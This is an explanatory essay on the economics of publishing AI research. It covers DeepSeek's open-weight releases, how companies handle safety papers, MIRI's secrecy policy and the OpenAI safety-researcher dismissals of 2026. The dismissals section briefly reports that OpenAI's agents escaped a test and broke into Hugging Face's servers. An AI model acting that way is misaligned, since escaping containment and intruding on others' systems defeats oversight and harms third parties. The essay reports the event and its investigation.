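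DeepMind's scientists also said that the company was reluctant to publish papers that made Gemini look worse than other companies' models. In these cases the company fears losing customers, even if the research contains nothing worth imitating. This motive is also commercial, but withholding papers for this reason is more worrying for science because it hides a product's faults as well as its methods.

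The amounts of money involved also favour this explanation. A hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers might have to pay each of them $1 million a year if they could not publish. If they would accept a fifth less in order to publish, roughly the discount that Stern found among biologists, allowing publication would save the company $200 million a year. But if the company invests $50 billion a year in AI, and publishing reduced the value of that investment by just half of one percent, it would lose $250 million. The saving on salaries mattered more when they were a large part of the cost of research. Computers now cost so much more than researchers that a company can easily afford the higher salaries it must pay if it forbids publication.

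Safety was more than an excuse for companies with products to protect. In its 2018 charter, more than four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce how much it published. People with nothing to sell have made similar arguments. After leaving Google, Hinton was among the researchers who called for a ban on making the most powerful models freely downloadable.

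It is hard to tell whether companies withhold research for safety or for profit, because most of what they would withhold for safety is also worth money. A description of how to train GPT-4 would have helped both criminals and competitors. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* in 2023 that competition was then a more important reason for withholding it than safety, though he expected safety to become more important. Cohere gives both reasons for holding back some of its data and performance improvements. Safety would be the more convincing explanation if companies often withheld dangerous results that had no commercial value, or published valuable ones once they had judged them safe.

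Some evidence suggests that companies can now more easily hire researchers without promising that they can publish. At the ICML conference in Seoul in July 2026, The Information found a constant line of young AI researchers with doctorates waiting to talk to OpenAI's staff. Leading companies can also offer computing power that universities cannot. According to Albergotti, even doctoral students at Stanford, which is comparatively well equipped, complained that they did not have enough for their research. A scientist who can do an experiment only at a company may accept its rules on publishing. And Sauermann and Roach found that some scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay anyway.

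Companies seem to need star researchers as much as ever and to have found other ways to attract them, since they do not pay $250 million to people who are easy to hire. This is close to what Sutskever expected in 2016, that openness would help with recruitment only for a time.

Smaller companies make this explanation harder to judge. ServiceNow uses its research group partly to convince potential recruits and customers that it is serious about AI, as we would expect of a company that has to work harder to attract them. Yet Socher said that publishing papers makes sense for a start-up only once it is making a profit. A small company may need the attention most but be unable to spare the time to publish or risk having its work copied.

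In the invented example, publication would have continued without the company's $30,000 gain, because the scientist's $80,000 exceeded the expected loss of $50,000. A tenfold increase in that loss stopped publication even though the gain remained. Easier hiring may have reduced what companies lost by keeping research secret, but competition better explains why they wanted secrecy. Competition does not make secrecy inevitable, since several Chinese companies facing the same competition have released capable models for anyone to download.

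### Attempts to reverse the trend

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is trying to persuade academics to stay in academia. The Information reported in June 2026 that he wanted them to publish more research openly, in response to the leading AI companies publishing less. In 2025 he pledged $100 million of his own money to the Laude Institute, a new organisation that supports computer-science research.

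Schneier and Sanders think universities should raise the pay of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers rather than try to match the pay of a few stars. They also want universities to protect academic freedom and to give credit in promotion decisions for public work such as maintaining free software. As an example of what universities can do, they cite Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published along with its data and development process.

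This widens what counts for recognition, and it might keep people who would otherwise feel they had to choose between useful work and promotion. Some people already turn companies down for reasons other than pay. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as professors and students leave universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

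Computing power may matter to researchers as much as pay or recognition. In January 2024 companies including Microsoft and Nvidia promised to contribute to the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that gives academics and start-ups free access to computers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued for much larger public funding, saying that otherwise a few companies will have most of the insights and find them hard to publish.

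All these efforts make universities more attractive but don't reduce what a company expects to lose by publishing, so they are more likely to change where researchers work than how open companies are. Konwinski's $100 million would cover less than two years of the pay Meta reportedly offered one person. It would also support 250 doctoral students for four years at $100,000 a year each, and they could publish everything they found.

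## DeepSeek and the release of open-weight models

While the leading American laboratories were restricting their papers, DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, gave away its best models and explained how it had built them. Its competitors could use both the models and the explanations, so sharing them would make sense only if DeepSeek valued recognition highly or lost very little from being copied.

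DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. According to The Information, DeepSeek relied entirely on his personal wealth until 2026, so it had no outside investors to demand a profit.

### What DeepSeek has released and kept back

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. DeepSeek has released its models this way since before it was famous. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that DeepSeek has used the MIT licence from R1 onwards. This licence lets companies run and sell the models without paying.

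- In May 2024 it released V2, with a paper on a new design that cut one of the model's main memory needs to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount.
- In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The paper explained how DeepSeek had trained it by rewarding correct answers, and described two methods that had not worked.
- In February 2025 it published several of the software tools it used to train and run its models.
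- In September 2025 *Nature* published an article on R1 after eight referees had reviewed it. No other leading language model had been through peer review at a major journal.
- In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek has not released its training data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training exactly, although *Nature*'s referees got it to say more about the kinds of data it had used. In January 2025, Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing models, started a project to recreate the missing parts of R1.

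By Dasgupta's standard, DeepSeek disclosed much more than the GPT-4 report did. Other people can use everything DeepSeek has released, though they can check only some of its claims about how it made the models.

### Liang's reasons

Liang had given only two press interviews by January 2025, in 2023 and 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates and annotates the 2024 interview, in which the interviewer asked him why he gave away innovations that rivals would copy.

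Liang replied that releasing models and publishing papers "do not cost us anything". He said technical people get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their innovations. He called openness more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one, and said it earned the company respect and made it attractive.

This is close to what Dasgupta says about disclosure, except that university researchers decide whether to publish, and at DeepSeek the company does. Much of the respect Liang described also goes to the company.

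When Liang said that openness is free, he meant that being copied does little harm, because secrecy keeps rivals away only for a time. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate, which rivals could not get by downloading a model. Dasgupta, by contrast, means that a medal costs little to give.

Liang attributed his researchers' effort more to curiosity than to recognition. The idea behind V2's memory saving came from one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months getting it to work. Liang thought the best people were drawn above all to the hardest problems. He said he hired for passion and curiosity, and that his staff often cared more about doing research than about making money. That sounds like a taste for science, but he did not say anyone had accepted lower pay.

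When asked, DeepSeek's founder said it would not follow OpenAI and the French company Mistral in closing its models. Two years later he was a little less definite. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reports only that DeepSeek was likely to keep its top models open.

An employer has a reason to tell the press that its staff are idealists, so Liang's later statements to investors are a useful check on such claims.

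### Why copying costs DeepSeek little

A transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors in May 2026 spread on the Chinese internet that July. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that software produced the transcript and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. However, 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that one of DeepSeek's institutional investors vouched for the contents.

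Liang told the investors that DeepSeek sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months. A server that lasted five years would bring in six times what it cost. He argued that releasing models openly does not reduce the revenue of a company content with this return, because outsiders who download the model cannot run it as cheaply. But if DeepSeek charged a hundred times its own costs, an outsider whose costs were twenty times DeepSeek's could undercut it.

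By these figures, DeepSeek could triple its price before such an outsider could compete, so openness does not force it to charge so little. Liang said that doubling the price would hardly reduce demand, so he was giving up nearly as much revenue as he earned. The twentyfold figure is probably too high as a general rule, because Microsoft, Amazon and others sold access to R1 in 2025.

Still, his reasoning explains how a company can publish valuable results without losing much. In the bargain that Gans and colleagues describe, even modest recognition is then enough to justify publishing.

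The December 2026 release is some evidence against this, because it makes the model cheaper for outsiders to run. DeepSeek disclosed a good deal, including its revenue per Huawei chip, which *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) puts at 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. But *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报, 2026) quotes an expert who says that some parts of the full service are not yet public, including the system that stores earlier calculations across many machines. DeepSeek could reuse stored results for 97.2% of its input, so this system must save it a lot of money. DeepSeek may not have finished preparing the system for release, or it may be holding it back to protect its cost advantage.

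### Other reasons to give a model away

Liang told the investors that the openness of Zhipu, a Chinese competitor, felt forced, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open all along. There are at least four commercial or political explanations for releasing open-weight models, and each predicts something that a desire for recognition does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Winning users and developers | The company starts charging for its models, or closes them, once it has enough customers |
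| Weakening competitors' prices | The company gives away what its competitors sell and keeps what it sells itself |
| Making up for a shortage of chips and an unknown name | The company closes its models once it is famous and has enough chips |
| Chinese government policy | Chinese companies open and close their models together, and favour Chinese chips |

Openness won DeepSeek users. After R1 came out, many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected it to their systems. Those that ran it on their own machines paid DeepSeek nothing, but others paid the company to run it for them, and business customers became its largest source of revenue. Yet a company that only wanted users could have released the weights and kept its methods secret. It would have had little reason to describe failed experiments or spend months answering *Nature*'s referees. DeepSeek also neglected its chatbot so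 badly that it once considered shutting it down.

DeepSeek's competitors also cut their prices after it released V2, which cost one yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance cut the price of its best model to match, and Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba followed. Liang said he had not expected this. A closed model at the same price could have started the price war, but open weights matter more for keeping prices down afterwards, since anyone with the right equipment can offer the same model.

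A shortage of chips is harder to rule out as a reason for releasing the weights. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders had. A company that cannot serve everyone loses less when others run its model. DeepSeek's lack of a famous name is a weaker explanation, because R1 made the company known around the world in January 2025 and it kept releasing its models.

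As an explanation, government policy fits the December 2026 release best. DeepSeek said it wanted to help other teams use Chinese chips, and *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, presents the release as a boost for the whole industry. A state AI fund also put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, according to Sinocism (2026), though that was only about 2% of the total. Liang told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent", according to The Low Down's translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. ChinaTalk interprets this mainly as an assurance that he would manage their money carefully.

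Policy and recognition can also work together. In 2024 Liang said that China should contribute to innovation instead of free-riding on other countries' work. A researcher who shares that view may want foreign recognition partly for China's sake.

### What Alibaba, Moonshot and Meta did

Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, has behaved much as a company seeking customers would. In July 2026 it claimed that its Qwen3.8 model was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Feng, 2026, *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic’s Fable 5*). The next month, it was reportedly planning to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earned from its next open-weight model (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model*).

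In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said had beaten Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba kept the weights closed and charged $1.50 per million input tokens. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, but the timing fits a company that shares its models until they are good enough to sell. The closed release also counts against the idea that government policy makes all Chinese companies share their models.

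Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, moved in the other direction. It kept its early models closed, and its Kimi chatbot was among the most popular in China until DeepSeek and larger companies took many of its users. It then released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025. The need to win back attention explains why Moonshot waited until it had fallen behind, which a desire for recognition does not. It has since continued to release the weights of very capable models, so it has not yet repeated Alibaba's change of policy.

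Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023 but later became more selective. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta offered developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He also wanted the United States to make open models easier to release so that it could compete with China, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

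Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say in September whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. In October it released Muse Spark Open. None of Zuckerberg's stated reasons for the release concerns recognition for researchers. Meta was also still trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it had fewer secrets worth keeping than they did.

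*梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026) reports that Liang said the models DeepSeek releases are the same ones it runs for its own customers. Unlike Alibaba and Meta, DeepSeek does not give away a weaker version and sell a better one.

### How far open models are behind

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the full gap is larger.

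Chinese companies have produced most of the best open models. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without two American releases in October, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than any Western one. Those releases, Muse Spark Open and the start-up Reflection's Beam, cut the gap between the best Chinese and American open models by about half.

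The companies that release their best models are therefore all behind the leaders. If DeepSeek overtook the leaders and still released its weights, the commercial explanations would look much weaker. Liang told investors only that he wanted to cut the gap with the United States to six months or three, and he has not yet had to choose between openness and the profits from having the world's best model.

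### Whether recognition keeps the staff

Liang told investors that he could compromise on anything except keeping his team together. He said DeepSeek loses fewer people than its competitors, but departures had been its biggest risk. *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* (刘, 2026) reports that he thought this risk had fallen considerably because the 2026 funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), had given employees share options. If recognition had been enough to keep people, the options would not have made so much difference.

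Openness may still help. In remarks collected elsewhere, Liang says that it gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together. He also says that employees cheered in the company's group chat after DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of its previous level. They seem to have been pleased that more people could use their work, which is closer to wanting to contribute to society than to wanting named credit.

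DeepSeek's researchers have other reasons to stay. They rarely work overtime and can spend about half their time on projects they choose. Like Stern's biologists, they are offered both freedom and the chance to publish, so it is hard to tell how much each is worth. Liang also said that half of the core researchers were labelling training data. DeepSeek does not publish that data, so the work can bring them little recognition outside the company.

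Named credit can even help researchers leave their employers. Tiezhen Wang, who has worked with Chinese developers at Hugging Face, argues that open releases let researchers keep credit for their work and remain able to change jobs, according to a podcast summary on brapodd.se. He also thinks the releases help companies recruit. Luo Fuli, a named author of the V2 paper, later left DeepSeek and went on to lead AI model development at Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company. At Meta, 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper had left by May 2025, according to Business Insider.

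Liang does not want DeepSeek to glorify individual researchers, and he describes them as ordinary people who work well together. But the company names them in its papers. Its report on V3, the model it released in December 2024, lists contributors alphabetically by first name, with an asterisk beside those who had already left.

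## Publishing research on AI safety

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by making them do what their developers intend or by testing how much they could help a criminal. A company usually gains less by hiding a safety method than by hiding a way to make its models more capable, and other people benefit greatly if every company uses the safety method. Dasgupta's account therefore predicts that researchers will want to publish safety findings and that even secretive companies will let them.

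The bargain that Gans and colleagues describe leads to the same prediction. In the earlier example, the company would publish if it expected imitation to cost it less than $110,000, and imitation of a safety method might cost it only $20,000.

The prediction could also come true for other reasons. An accident at one company could bring regulation on all of them, so a company may want its rivals to copy its safety methods whether or not its researchers care about recognition. And some safety research does help sell products. OpenAI made ChatGPT useful partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers, a method that safety researchers had helped develop.

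### What companies publish and hold back

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
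| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Safety papers multiplied in the same years that the leading companies became more secretive, but most of the papers came from outside those companies. Google DeepMind's researchers helped write 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI's 74 and Anthropic's 51, together at most about a tenth of the total. DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, so its staff more often worked on projects that others led.

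These counts leave out blog posts and technical reports, where companies put much of their safety work. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* covered 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by DeepMind. The share about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. However, readers pointed out that Finke had missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog.

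Safety's share of a company's papers can also rise without the company publishing more safety papers. If a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, and then cuts the others to 20, safety's share rises from 20% to 50%. One reader thought something like this had happened, because the leading companies rarely share research that improves their best models but often still publish safety work, including commercially useful work.

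Companies are less open about some kinds of safety research than others. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and focused less on problems that arise after release, such as bias.

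Publishing a finding of that second kind can cost a company money even if no rival would copy it. If the finding shows customers that a chatbot is unreliable and the company loses $300,000 in sales (an invented figure), the company is better off keeping it quiet. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Most of their comments concerned appearances, and researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Safety researchers at DeepMind also told Finke that permission to publish was getting harder to obtain.

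These accounts come from only a few people, and former employees may have grievances. But the accounts match what DeepMind's scientists said about papers that made Gemini look bad. The prediction that companies will publish safety research therefore holds best for methods, which make a company look responsible, and worst for evidence that its own product is unsafe.

### Rivals working together

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for faults such as flattering users and helping with misuse, and each company published its findings. This is stronger evidence of openness than a count of papers, because each company let its closest rival publish faults in its products. The companies had agreed to the exchange in advance, much like the scientists Strevens describes who sign a contract to share.

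According to FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Unite on Safety Warning*, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations warned in a joint paper the same year that developers might lose the ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. Recognition probably explains little of this. With so many authors, each gets a small share of the credit, and a warning is not much of a discovery. The long list of names was more useful for persuading others to take the warning seriously.

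By 2026 the rivals were also paying for other people's research. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI reports that the fund's earlier backers included Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. The fund has £27 million for about 60 projects, or about £450,000 each. Like the base salary in Dasgupta's argument, a grant pays researchers whether or not they succeed.

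### Forums and academic journals

Safety researchers can win recognition from two groups of peers. One reads conference papers and journals. The other reads LessWrong, a discussion site where members vote on one another's posts, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even researchers who work in AI alignment have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, usually by posting good work on LessWrong.

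Posting on the forums is much faster than publishing at a conference. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. A forum post is also dated, so it can establish priority immediately.

Posting on LessWrong establishes priority only among people who read the site. One commenter there, who had shown posts from the site to machine-learning researchers, said some of them had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Another commenter warned that people who publish only on LessWrong risk having their ideas stolen and will get fewer citations. James Sakoda had the same trouble getting credit for his checkerboard model, although he had published it in a journal.

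David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wants researchers who post their work on forums to write for academics as well. In *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023), he says he told them that people they had never met might have valuable expertise. They replied that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine-learning papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow.

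He also suspected that staying out of academic journals protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come to them and nobody more skilled arrives to outdo them. Several readers disagreed, since anyone can read a forum post. They thought the researchers found academic writing tedious or not worth the time.

The best objection is that publishing takes time from other work. One commenter, who had worked on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper, thought that getting some projects into a conference could halve the other useful work that got done. He reached neuroscientists through blog posts and conversation instead. Sometimes, when he discussed a published paper with its author, he learned that he might be the first outsider, apart from the referees, to have read it carefully.

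Another commenter answered that researchers who consider only their own gains and losses will publish too little, because most of the benefit goes to other people. As an invented example, suppose that turning a post into a paper takes 100 hours, brings the author recognition worth 60 hours of work, and saves 40 readers five hours each. The benefits total 260 hours, but the author loses 40 by writing the paper. Recognition is supposed to close this gap, but it falls short here because the author's own peers do not value academic papers enough.

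This supports Krueger only if the paper saves readers time. A forum post is better for a half-formed idea that ten specialists will read. A preprint is a reasonable compromise for finished work, though arXiv's moderators reject posts that do not look like research papers.

Some researchers are now trying to combine the two systems. *An Alignment Journal* (2026) announces a journal that will pay its reviewers, publish their names and have them write a summary of each paper. According to a later post about the journal's features, a few popular forum posts get close scrutiny but most get little expert review, partly because universities do not reward people for reviewing them. Publishing reviewers' names would give careful reviewers some recognition, which anonymous reviewers at machine-learning conferences lack.

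### Prizes for alignment research

The AI Alignment Prize tried to encourage research with money and recognition. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with funding from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. The three wrote in *From Announcement* that the first round went so well that they tripled the planned $5,000 payout. Interest then fell, according to a history of the prize by NunoSempere and others.

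| Round | Entries | Winners | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (late 2017) | 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Fourth (late 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The money paid per entry rose from $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, just as people stopped entering. They could not have known in advance how much each entry would earn, but the pattern suggests that small sums of money were not what attracted them.

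Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in *Announcement* (2019). In the discussion that followed, Slepnev said that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought recognition was a stronger motive but hard to supply "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". Each time entries fell, winning also became less impressive, which discouraged people from entering the next round.

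This is a problem for the claim that recognition is cheap, because a new prize may have to run for years before researchers care much about winning it.

The prize produced some work. One entrant said that without it they would probably not have written an essay setting out their research programme, or would have written it much later. Others considered entering but decided against it, and some felt that the winners were mostly established researchers who would have done the same work anyway. One reader defended giving early prizes to such people, arguing that newcomers will spend six months on an idea only once they trust that the prize will still exist by the time they finish.

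A later contest attracted far more entries. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, asked for ways to get an AI model to report truthfully what it knows, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them. The prizes were larger, up to $20,000, but ARC had also set a single well-defined problem, and the field had grown since 2018.

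The contest did not solve the problem, which ARC continued to work on. It may have been more useful for finding people. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names Jacob Hilton, who was then at OpenAI and now runs ARC. Another winner took $10,000 and asked to remain anonymous, so that person evidently was not seeking recognition.

Through his fund, Max Harms awards prizes for finished research on corrigibility, which means making AI systems accept correction from people. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in prizes, on top of $27,000 awarded in July, and plans to give more than $60,000 in December. Harms passed over the most famous researchers to help people who were not yet well known. This counteracts the Matthew effect, but it also gives up the easiest way to make a new prize prestigious. The prizes cannot have motivated work that was already finished,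 so Harms hopes to make them regular and large enough that researchers will work towards them.

### When publishing does harm

Dasgupta's argument assumes that other people are better off when a discovery becomes public. Publishing some safety findings could do harm, for instance by showing how to make a model more capable or exactly how it could help someone build a weapon. The priority rule rewards researchers for publishing these findings too.

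Suppose that a finding is worth 200 to other safety researchers but has a 5% chance of enabling an accident that costs 10,000. The expected harm is 500, so society is better off if it stays secret. But publishing brings its discoverer recognition worth 50, and keeping quiet brings nothing. (All these numbers are invented.)

Caution by most researchers may not be enough to prevent harm. If ten teams make the discovery and each independently has a 20% chance of judging it safe to publish, there is an 89% chance that at least one will judge it safe. If only the least worried team publishes, it gets the recognition, and the other nine have given that up without preventing the harm.

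In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that was one of the first organisations to study AI alignment, decided to stop publishing most of its research. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

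MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and it could not predict what else the answers might make possible. It gave interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors and will never make a computer faster, so publishing it is safe. People who knew probability theory went on to build systems that can recognise a cat in a photograph, although the theory alone cannot. MIRI did not know which example its own results would resemble.

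MIRI also argued that secrecy helped its researchers think. Some had been avoiding whole areas in case an idea turned out to be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. They also spent less effort making their ideas persuasive to outsiders. MIRI found the prospect of publication a distraction, whereas Dasgupta expects it to make researchers work harder.

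MIRI expected that keeping results private would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support. In open science, institutes use publications for all of these purposes. An institute can manage without them only if its donors already trust it, and MIRI had been building its reputation for years. It also recognised that the longer it kept a result private, the more likely others were to spend time rediscovering it.

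At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had hoped to protect had largely failed, and in 2024 it turned towards policy and public outreach. Readers discuss this change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The problem was very hard, so the failure does not show that secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders had little chance to find errors in the work, and they still cannot judge how dangerous publishing it would have been.

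Researchers increasingly publish a finding but leave out the dangerous part. For example, researchers removed sensitive questions from WMDP, a 2024 test of whether AI models know things that would help someone build weapons, before releasing it. This protects the public and still earns the researchers recognition, but other people can check less of the work.

Computer-security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish it once the maker has fixed it or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed. The discoverer still gets the recognition, but a little later. This works well for a flaw that somebody can repair, but instructions for a biological weapon would still be dangerous to publish after any deadline.

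### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Safety researchers also share findings privately with outside evaluators, who can check a company's claims without everything being made public. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

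OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, reporting that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 joint paper on monitoring AI reasoning before they joined OpenAI.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

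The researchers deny mishandling information. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to ensuring its AI systems can be monitored. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

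The fired safety researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to do things that were a normal part of their jobs a week earlier.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule about confidential information while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. The details an evaluator needs to judge a system may also be the ones a competitor would most like to have. Without knowing what the three shared, outsiders cannot tell whether it was more than METR and the other companies needed.

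Recognition gives employees little reason to risk their jobs by sharing information with evaluators. METR's name goes on its report, and an employee who privately explains a system to METR gets no publication from it. If OpenAI's remaining researchers now think a misjudged message could get them fired, they have good reason to share less with evaluators, even if they would still happily publish a paper the company had approved.

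## The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026

OpenAI fell out with many of the world's leading mathematicians three weeks before the news that it had dismissed its safety researchers. It had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, after starting work on the day it heard a rumour that somebody else had already solved it. Dasgupta's argument should apply well to mathematics, since theorems are hard to sell.

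### The problem and the prize

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and aircraft designers and weather forecasters use them. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call a blow-up. Real fluids cannot reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would mean that the equations sometimes fail to describe them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize.

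The official statement of the problem allows four answers. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, a fluid can blow up under a smoothly varying outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume it makes no difference. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa thought it might matter and spent several years using outside forces to produce blow-ups in related equations, but their forces were too rough to satisfy the Clay rules.

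### A year's work and a mistaken rumour

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this approach about a year before the dispute. Buckmaster calls it a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, and put their drafts into Codex.

On 15 August 2026 they proved that a smooth force can make the Euler equations blow up. These equations describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a fluid's motion. A week later they had checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. They could have published then, but an AI model had written the proof and Buckmaster found it horrendous to read. They decided to work out what it meant and publish an ordinary mathematical paper along with the Lean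 version.

OpenAI's side of the dispute comes mainly from its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September the company heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved the Euler problem, not the prize problem. Since 28 August OpenAI had been training a new model, which was doing unusually well in mathematics. The company set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

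Buckmaster learned that a rumour was spreading and wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September. He said that he and Alpöge had results they were confident in and would post them soon. The mathematician replied the same day that details would help OpenAI avoid competing with them, and offered computing power. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week.

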